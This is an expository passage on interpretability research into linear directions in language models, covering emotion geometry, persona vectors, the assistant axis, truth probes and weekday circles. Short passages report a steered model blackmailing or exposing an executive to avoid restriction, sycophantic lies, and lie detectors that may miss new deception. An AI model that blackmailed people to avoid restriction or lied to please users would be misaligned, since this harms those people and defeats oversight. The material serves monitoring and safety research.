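The test shows that tone and sentiment can be adjusted separately, at least in this model. It gives less evidence about whether sentiment itself needs more dimensions, because the tone vectors were averaged over good and bad outcomes together. They therefore represent what formal writing has in common, not how a formal complaint differs from formal praise.

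### Two dimensions of emotion, and many more

Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales. *Valence* is how pleasant an emotion is, and *arousal* is how intense or energetic it is. Joy and calm are both pleasant but differ in arousal, as do anger and sadness, which are both unpleasant. Valence is close to what sentiment means in the film-review experiments.

Researchers look for these scales in a model by computing one vector per emotion and applying principal component analysis to the set. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction along which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones.

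In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic computed a direction for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average activation over all the emotions from the average on that emotion's stories. The first principal component of these directions closely matched human valence ratings for the 45 emotions that had them, and the second matched arousal ratings.

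*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B before post-training. Hollowell then compared models of different sizes in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026). The last two columns below give correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

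| Model | Variation on first component | Variation on second component | Match with valence | Match with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 15% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 31.9% | 12.7% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 29.2% | 13.6% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B, chat | 27.3% | 12.9% | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 26.7% | 13.4% | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Valence is steadier than arousal. In the base Gemma model, the third component accounted for 11.6% of the variation, nearly as much as the second. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on only the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer lined up with the second component, so Hollowell did not count that result as replicated. The first component accounted for less of the variation in larger models, but it matched valence about as well.

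The two components are enough to separate anger from sadness, but together they account for only 40–45% of the variation among the 171 emotions in these models. The rest of the variation lies in other directions.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance using Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, one component correlated with valence at 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining several components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and the emotions formed a rough circle on the two resulting axes.

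With several components, it is fairly easy to get a good fit to 27 emotions, so the researchers' check on 44,728 English words is more informative. The correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context that a single word can't provide.

They also steered the models along each axis while the models continued neutral stories and answered factual questions. On a five-point scale, steering shifted the text's valence by up to 0.75 points in the pleasant direction and 0.73 in the unpleasant one. Steering raised arousal by 0.50 points but lowered it by only 0.16. Steering valence in either direction also raised arousal, as one might expect, since people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant writing as more intense.

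In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) estimated a much higher number of dimensions. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier could tell their activations apart. By a standard measure of how evenly variation is spread, 20 emotions in Gemma 2 9B occupied about 17 dimensions, and 16 emotions in Mistral 7B occupied 9 to 14.

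The measure may explain part of this. The classifiers for Gemma were more than 90% accurate on average, so most pairs of emotions were nearly the same distance apart, and 20 equally distant points need 19 dimensions. Choi and Weber attribute some of the spread to noise and don't claim a fixed number of dimensions. They also found a slight curve, with neutral text at the bottom of a V and pleasant and unpleasant emotions on its two arms, but flat subspaces approximated it well.

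The number of directions also depends on whose emotion the model is representing. Sofroniew and colleagues compared vectors for the current speaker's emotions in a dialogue with vectors for the other person's. Both sets had the same arrangement, with similar emotions close together, but the two vectors for any one emotion were nearly at right angles. A monitor using only the current speaker's "sad" vector could miss a reply to someone else's sadness.

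Neither set worked as a lasting record of a character's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect what a character felt even when the conversation was about something else. It was 39–83% accurate on test dialogues, compared with about 7% for random guessing among 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had picked up quirks of its training data, and that any lasting state is either nonlinear or something the model retrieves from earlier text when needed.

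A single emotion vector can still change what a model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into a rating for each activity. The ratings ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

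The same group steered an early version of the model in a test where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being restricted. Adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm" made blackmail more common. With "calm" strongly reduced, though, the model often revealed the executive's affair to the whole company instead. That doesn't count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate alone would have understated the harm.

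### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied the same approach to character traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. They called the results persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. An automated process takes a plain-language description of a trait and produces responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference in means between the two groups. Developers can use it to monitor a trait, steer a model, or detect changes in character after further training.

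Persona vectors seem to measure degrees of a trait reasonably well. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a language model to write system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot) that called for a trait at five levels of strength. The activations' scores on the persona vector rose roughly linearly with the requested level. But the test used only five prompts per level, and a prompt that asks for a trait is easier to recognise than a trait that emerges in conversation.

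*PERSONA* (2026) tested steering vectors for both ends of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Adding more of a vector made the trait steadily stronger, according to judges from three AI companies. Traits that the model already showed strongly had little room to increase, and traits that conflicted with its safety training were harder to bring out.

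*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found Big Five directions that separated adjectives for opposite ends of each trait, but steering along them did not override prompts that explicitly described a personality. The researchers suggest that a trait may occupy a small subspace instead of one direction, or may not be linear at all. Either would be unsurprising, since each Big Five trait is an average of many different habits.

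Trait vectors also overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports correlations between several of them, including agreeableness and openness. When the researchers forced the vectors to be at right angles, steering became much less effective, apparently because the overlapping part had contributed to the effect. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), simply adding several vectors together made the text much less fluent before the personality had changed much. The overlap may depend partly on the method, since the directions that *Linear Personality Probing* found by regression were close to right angles.

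*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering against an unwanted trait while the model ran reduced the trait to below 6% in every model tested. The models had not shown the traits very strongly before steering, at 4–34%. Coherence stayed above 89% except when the researchers steered Llama away from making things up, which lowered it to 40%.

The researchers then trained models on examples of the traits, which raised the rates to 89–100%. They also tried steering during this training, which is meant to stop a model from acquiring a trait. This kept the text coherent but only partly prevented the change. The persona vectors also appeared to overlap with refusal, which made the models safer in most cases, except for sycophancy in Llama. The results come from single runs, so small differences between them may not mean much.

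### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters instead of separate traits. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and trickster, and collected 1,200 responses per role. They averaged the activations on the responses that fitted a role to get that role's vector.

Between 4 and 19 principal components were needed to cover 70% of the variation among these vectors, depending on the model. Character therefore has more than one dimension, but its largest component was much the same in all three models, running from fantastical or theatrical roles to evaluators, analysts and consultants. The models' default assistant character was almost at the professional end of this component and somewhere in the middle of the others. The remaining components were harder to interpret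 and differed more between models.

The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on the identity of a role. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering further could produce mystical or poetic prose.

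A model can also move along the axis during an ordinary conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end when discussing code or editing text, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis.

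A model's position on the axis partly predicted whether it would give harmful replies. In each test conversation, the model first answered an unrelated question in a given role and then received a harmful request. The correlation between its position after the first answer and the rate of harmful replies to the request was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in those rates. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies.

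To stop the drift, the researchers used activation capping. If an activation's projection on the axis is below a chosen minimum, capping adds just enough of the axis to reach that minimum. With a minimum of 6.1, for example, an activation with a projection of 4.8 would gain 1.3 along the axis, while one at 8 would not change. Capping is gentler than ordinary steering because it changes only activations that have moved too far. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

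The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, but doesn't identify the character it has moved to. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues think the assistant's character probably doesn't correspond to one linear direction, and that some of it may lie in the model's weights without appearing explicitly in its activations.

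## Is truthfulness a single direction?

One direction is enough to distinguish true from false simple factual statements, if researchers choose the layer well and use varied examples to find the direction. It works much less well when the model has to count or calculate, and it can miss some kinds of lying.

Researchers also use "truthfulness" to mean different things. Some give the model statements and test whether its activations distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Others test whether the model's own answer to a question is correct, or whether the model is lying, for example by giving a different answer than it does under neutral conditions. A direction that works for one of these tests may not work for the others.

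Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied complete statements in Llama 2 models. To find where in the text to look, they ran a model twice on a prompt asking whether a statement was true, first with a statement that Toronto is in Canada and then with one that Chicago is in Canada. They then copied individual activations from the first run into the second. Copying activations from the end of the statement, including its full stop, pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". The full stop seems to hold a summary of the statement, much as a comma in a film review can hold a summary of its sentiment.

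In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, activations at the final full stop clearly separated true from false statements on a single topic. The direction also worked across topics. Probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy.

Predictability alone doesn't explain the truth directions, although true sentences are usually more likely than false ones. Negated sentences help distinguish truth from predictability, because the most likely way to continue "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. In the statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 for plain statements and −0.89 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that made no factual claims.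 These probes did worse than guessing on some of the factual datasets, especially where true statements were the less likely ones.

### Truth and negation

Negation also exposed a weakness in the truth probes themselves. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that an earlier classifier, which its developers trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by adding a second direction. They approximate the activation at a statement's final full stop as

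x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, and τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

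Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). After subtracting the topic average, four statements about Paris have the following activations.

| Statement | τ | p | x − μ | Projection on the affirmative direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −2.24 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −1.34 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 1.34 |

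Using only the two affirmative statements gives a difference in means of (2, 4), or a unit direction of (0.45, 0.89). The last column shows each statement's projection onto this direction. The projection is correctly positive for "Paris is in France" and negative for "Paris is in Australia", but it is also negative for the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" and positive for the false statement "Paris is not in France". The general direction (1, 0) classifies all four correctly.

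If t_P were (0, 1) instead, both negated statements would have a projection of zero onto the affirmative direction. Bürger and colleagues found something similar at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, where the affirmative direction did not separate true negated statements from false ones.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found an almost complete reversal in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a complete reversal gives 0. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

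Describing how a model represents true and false statements differently takes two dimensions, but one is enough to tell which statements are true. When Bürger and colleagues combined affirmative and negated statements, two principal components accounted for more than 60% of the variation related to truth. They found no third component of similar importance when they added statements joined by "and" or "or".

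A lie detector built from the general direction, with an adjustment for polarity, was 94% accurate on topics it had not been trained on. An ordinary linear probe that had also been trained on both polarities did about as well. On statements with "and" or "or", the lie detector's accuracy fell to 75% and the ordinary probe's fell to 70%.

The detector's advantage was larger on lies that Llama 3 8B produced itself. In one scenario, the model played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with termites, and told the buyer that it knew of no bugs. The detector was 95% accurate on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, while the ordinary probe was 79% accurate. The test was small, and one of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, but it suggests that a direction learned from simple facts can also help detect some lies in conversation.

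Even so, the two directions do not contain all of the model's information about truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so some of the information seems to be tied to the topic.

### From recalled facts to counting and arithmetic

If models represent recalled facts along one direction but need something more complicated for reasoning, a single direction should separate true from false better for statements that require only recall than for statements that require reasoning. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested this with true and false statements that take different numbers of steps to check. The six factual tasks, F0 to F5, all use the locations of cities, so the later tasks need more steps but no new kind of knowledge. Three other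 tasks, A1 to A3, use arithmetic.

| Task | What the model must check | Example | Variation along the truth direction, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| F1 | one negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| F3 | a count over two cities | exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France | 3.3% |
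| F4 | a count over five cities | exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | exactly two of six listed cities are in Germany and one is in Greece | 1.1% |
| A1 | one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each task at every layer, reading the activation at the final full stop. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The numbers here come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

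On F0 to F3, probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers. On the arithmetic tasks and the longer counting tasks, probes could detect truth only in much later layers, as expected if the model first has to work out the result. F3 looks like a counting task but behaved like simple recall. With only two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting.

Poulis and colleagues then examined negation layer by layer. From layer 4, a probe trained on F0 was nearly perfect on F0, but between layers 4 and 10 it had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated statements of F1, meaning that it systematically labelled true statements false and false ones true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe began to work on both F0 and F1.

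The balance between Bürger and colleagues' two directions explains the change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. That ratio is close to the 4 to 1 in the Paris example, where the affirmative direction reverses true and false for negated statements. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was falling.

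Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional picture was accurate at layer 12, the layer they studied, but Poulis and colleagues conclude that it describes a passing stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of this in Llama 2 13B. They compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the direction that does so for the negated statements. Over successive layers, the two directions were first opposite, then at right angles, and finally the same. For simple facts, then, the later layers have something close to a single truth direction.

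That direction did not extend to counting. At layer 25, probes trained on F0 transferred well to F1 and F2 but much less well to the longer counting tasks. Even a probe trained on F3 did little better than guessing on F4 (AUROC 0.57), although one trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. Truth was therefore partly readable in F4, but along a different direction.

The researchers varied the length of the list to find where the difficulty began. Probes trained and tested on lists of the same length scored almost perfectly with two cities but only about 0.8 with three. Scores changed little with four or five cities, so the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

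Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. A probe trained on one-step calculations did well on other one-step calculations, but worse with two operations and worse again with three. Even after training on two operations, the AUROC on three stayed below 0.65. The one-step arithmetic probe averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2, so truth about a sum and truth about a city can share a direction. The boundary lies closer to the point where the model has to keep track of intermediate results than to the division between facts and mathematics.

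The last column of the table shows that the truth direction accounts for only 1% of the variation in the activations in one-step arithmetic, but the probe still separates correct from incorrect sums well. In two- and three-step arithmetic, true and false statements overlap more and more, even along the best direction the probe found.

These experiments are good evidence that truthfulness can lie along a single direction in some tasks and not in others, because the label, the models and the place of measurement stay the same while the task changes. They are weaker evidence about how the models represent truth in those other tasks. Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes on the final token, so the truth of a harder statement could be present in a nonlinear form or at another token. Harder statements were also longer.

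They did not test whether the models could answer the questions, either. A model that can't count the German cities in a list may have no answer to represent. Vicidomini warns that measuring a task a model can't perform produces noise that researchers can easily mistake for a distributed representation. Lack of ability could explain much of the low readability of three-step arithmetic. It doesn't by itself explain the poor transfer from F3 to F4, since F4 had a readable signal of its own. That transfer may have been poor because the F3 probe learned only whether both cities match the country, which would be of little use for a longer list.

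### Known facts and the final full stop

A model's knowledge could affect whether truthfulness lies along a single direction for simple facts too. Vicidomini tested this with pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the sentences share. Vicidomini used the main direction of these differences, called the axis, as the single truth direction and compared it with a linear probe trained on the full activations. The table gives the AUROC of each in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

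| Statements | Axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts that the model reproduces | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini gave the model the openings of 200 CounterFact statements, and it completed 32% of them correctly. Truth was clearly harder to read on CounterFact than on the common facts. Vicidomini interprets the gap between the axis and the probe as a measure of dimensionality, and argues that truth lies mostly along one direction when the model knows a fact but is spread across more directions when it doesn't.

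The evidence for this is thin. The gap is only slightly larger for mostly unknown facts (0.062) than for known ones (0.051). Vicidomini says that within each family of models the gap shrinks as knowledge increases, but the study's figures contradict this in at least three families. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B completed slightly fewer facts than the base version (34% against 36%), yet its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098). Qwen2.5-1.5B completed more facts than the 0.5-billion-parameter version, and the larger Granite model completed more than the smaller one, but both had slightly larger gaps.

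A linear probe also uses a single direction, since it scores each activation with one set of weights. The gap therefore shows that the best direction for reading truth differs from the direction along which true and false sentences differ most, but not that reading truth takes more than one direction. The jump to 0.203 on mixed material is more informative, because it suggests that the direction of greatest difference changes with the type of statement.

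The results also depend on whether the sentences end with a full stop. If they do, the last token is the same in both sentences of a pair, so any difference in the activation there must come from earlier in the text. Otherwise, the last token is part of the word that makes the sentence true or false, such as "star" or "planet", and the difference between the activations includes the identity of that word as well as anything the model has computed about truth.

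Vicidomini ran the test on six models, with and without the full stop. Without it, the average AUROC was 0.534 before the first layer, when it should have been 0.5. The average gap between the axis and the full probe fell from 0.094 to 0.016, disappearing in one model and becoming negative in another. Leaving out a punctuation mark could therefore make truth look almost perfectly one-dimensional. Marks and Tegmark had noticed a related problem when they read activations at the last word instead of the full stop. Statements ending in "China" sometimes formed a group, whether or not they were true.

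### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Statements about cities and sums cover only a small part of what people mean by truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitional (how many sides a triangle has), empirical (how many chromosomes humans have), logical (what follows from a rule of inference), fictional (what holds within a story, such as Peter Pan's ability to fly) and ethical (whether an action is wrong).

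A linear probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four, which suggests that their representations overlap at least partly.

The probes did much worse on two kinds of lying. To produce sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model science questions without any context, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert who believed a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to match the expert's, they counted the new answer as a lie. They compared these cases with ones where the expert agreed with the model's original answer. The model switched to the expert's answer on only 8.5% of the questions.

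In the other test, which the researchers call expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement then does what the user asked, so they counted false statements as honest and true ones as lies.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 or lower on these two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying for anyone who wants to monitor a chatbot. The expectation-inverted test is harder to interpret, because its labels would give a score near 0 to a probe that perfectly detected literal truth.

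Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best separate probes. They conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one dataset fails to find it. In their account, a model has a spectrum of directions at once, from ones that work for every kind of truth to ones that work for only one.

The joint probe shows that one direction can fit all this material. But its training data included the two kinds of lying that the other probes had failed on, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector. The probe also can't be measuring only literal truth. Its output must depend on the instruction too, because the same false sentence counts as false after an ordinary request for a fact but as honest after an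 instruction to be dishonest.

They supported the spectrum account by removing directions one at a time. After finding a direction that worked across all the datasets, they projected it out of the activations and trained a new joint probe on what was left. They found five such directions, at right angles to one another and each fairly accurate across the datasets, so even the general part of truthfulness has more than one direction. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model lies about insider trading.

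They next removed these shared directions, as well as those that only some datasets shared, and trained a new probe on each dataset. Each probe was still accurate on its own dataset but close to chance on the others. In another experiment, erasing the information about one kind of truth left probes for the other kinds accurate on their own kind, but these probes no longer transferred to some of the remaining kinds. This suggests that different kinds of truth share some directions but not others.

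Truth probes may do poorly on sycophantic lies partly because of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

### When are two truth directions different?

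Researchers often compare directions by their cosine similarity, but two probes can give nearly the same scores and still have a low cosine. Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. One probe has weights (1, 2) and another has weights (1, −2). Their cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, but they rank most examples in nearly the same order because the first number largely determines both scores.

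Ying and colleagues therefore used a cosine that takes the variation into account, known as the Mahalanobis cosine:

(w₁ᵀΣw₂) / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In the example, the result is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92. The correction matters in real models because their activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations, which have 8,192 numbers each, have fewer than 100 effective dimensions.

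The weighted cosine predicted how well a probe would transfer from one dataset to another with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, even when probes transferred very well between them. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe already classifies the data well, another whose scores closely match it will too. The measure is therefore a better way to compare probes, but it doesn't explain why the model represents different kinds of truth as it does.

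### The case for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found much less support for a single truthfulness direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to tell whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven sets of questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on one of the three general-knowledge sets also worked on the other two, but transfer mostly failed elsewhere, especially to or from the biology and mathematics sets. They report that Orgad and colleagues had already found similar failures across a wide range of question-answering datasets.

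Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs of probes in their main experiment had a cosine below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, or nearly at right angles. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees, so such probes can still overlap considerably. The researchers also trained probes that could use only a few of the activation's numbers, and probes for different tasks mostly used different ones. This is weak evidence of separate representations, because a single number need not correspond to a distinct feature, and several numbers may carry much the same information.

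*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports smaller cosines between correctness directions for school science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17. These low cosines don't necessarily mean poor transfer either, because Ying and colleagues found good transfer even when ordinary cosines were near zero.

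Azizian and colleagues have a stronger argument from transfer, which is a more direct test. When they trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself. They also combined the directions for the six tasks to build one for the seventh, and this did worse too. A classifier made of 16 small neural networks did no better than the linear probe.

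This makes it hard to control a probe's errors on a new task. The researchers tried to set a threshold that would pass no more than 30% of wrong answers as correct. Ordinary probes passed 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers recognised from 52% to 24%.

The spectrum account can explain why probes for separate tasks differ, since each may combine general and specific directions in different proportions. It explains less well why a probe fails on a task left out of training. The two groups' results agree more than their papers' titles suggest. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it did only slightly worse than the separate probes, and Ying and colleagues' joint probe also worked on everything it had been trained on. In both studies,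 good results on the training tasks did not guarantee good results on new ones.

Training probes on more varied data may narrow the gap. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better than probes trained on one. The studies also differ in what they measure. Marks and Tegmark tested simple statements that the models were very likely to understand, while Azizian and colleagues tested the correctness of the models' own answers. A probe for correct answers may partly detect a question's difficulty or how familiar its subject is, and the signs of difficulty probably differ between biology and arithmetic.

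### Changing a model's answers

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a truth direction controls the model's output. They prompted Llama 2 to label statements about Spanish words as true or false while they shifted its activations along the direction. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, using statements about cities and their negations. This direction scored 0.85, and it scored 0.97 in the reverse test, where they shifted true statements toward false.

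Linear probes trained on the same data had much weaker effects, 0.33 and 0.52, although they classified the Spanish statements about as accurately. This fits the distinction between directions for reading a property and directions along which a model writes it. But a direction that separated likely from unlikely text also had sizeable effects, 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood were closely correlated in these Spanish statements, so some of the control may have come from likelihood.

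Ying and colleagues tested whether steering would make Llama 3.1 8B favour correct answers to 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Most of the directions specific to one dataset helped slightly. On average, they raised this ratio by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered it further than the general one did.

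These effects are too small to flip many answers. The test also favoured directions from factual datasets, because all its questions were factual, whereas the general direction had to cover sycophancy as well. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, while the specific directions do affect its output. If so, a general truth direction could help to monitor a model but be of little use for making it more truthful.

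Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports a similar difference for deception. A probe could read a deception direction even in model families it had not been trained on, but adding the direction to honest runs produced incoherent text instead of lies in all eight attempts. Subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. The samples are very small, and many of the lies came from the same role-play prompt, so the direction may partly represent role-play rather than lying.

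## Why do numbers and days of the week need more than one direction?

A single direction separates true statements from false ones much less well when a model has to count or calculate. Part of the reason may be how models represent quantities. Days of the week repeat, so Sunday comes just before Monday, but a straight line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days furthest apart. Several language models arrange the days around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and place each number on several circles.

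### Circles for days and months

A circle is a counterexample to "one property, one direction" only if it is irreducible, as Engels and colleagues define the term. This means that no rotation or shift of the axes makes its two coordinates independent, or keeps one at zero for a whole class of inputs while the other varies.

A circle of weekdays meets both conditions. If the first number is 0.62, the second must be either 0.78 (Tuesday) or −0.78 (Sunday), so the two numbers are not independent. No straight line passes through more than two of the seven days, so no choice of axes makes one of the numbers zero for most days.

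Real activations are noisier, so the researchers measured how close a representation comes to splitting. They grouped the SAE features of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters with similar directions, then ranked the clusters by how hard they were to split. Circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They found few other clusters like these that they could interpret, and they don't know whether multi-dimensional representations are rare or their method misses them.

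A model can represent the days of the week in a circle without being able to do arithmetic with them. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven intervals. GPT-2 answered 8 of the 49 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, while Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama 143.

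To test whether Mistral and Llama use their circles, the researchers changed the starting day inside the model. In a prompt about Monday, for example, they moved the activation at "Monday" to Friday's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this pushed the model towards the answer for Friday almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing the five largest principal components. In layer 8 of Mistral, changing the day within the plane found using the SAE clusters had 78% of the effect of changing it on a circle fitted directly to the activations.

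The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral takes the day from the angle. On the circle, "very early" on a given day fell toward the previous day, and "very late" fell toward the next. These results are good evidence that the models read the starting day from a circle, but they don't show how the models add days to it.

### Thursday plus five days

The obvious way to add days would be to rotate around a circle. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day d sits at an angle of 360° × d/7, so neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Thursday is day 3, at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43). Adding five days means rotating by another 257.1 degrees, to 411.4 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 51.4 degrees, which is Tuesday. The method needs no special rule for passing Sunday, because a full turn returns to the same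 point.

In coordinates, turning the point (x, y) through an angle β gives

x′ = x cos β − y sin β
y′ = x sin β + y cos β.

For an interval of five days, cos β is −0.22 and sin β is −0.97, and the formulas turn Thursday's coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) into Tuesday's (0.62, 0.78). Each term multiplies a number that depends on the starting day by a number that depends on the interval. A model can't compute these products with a fixed weighted sum of its activations, so it needs a non-linear step.

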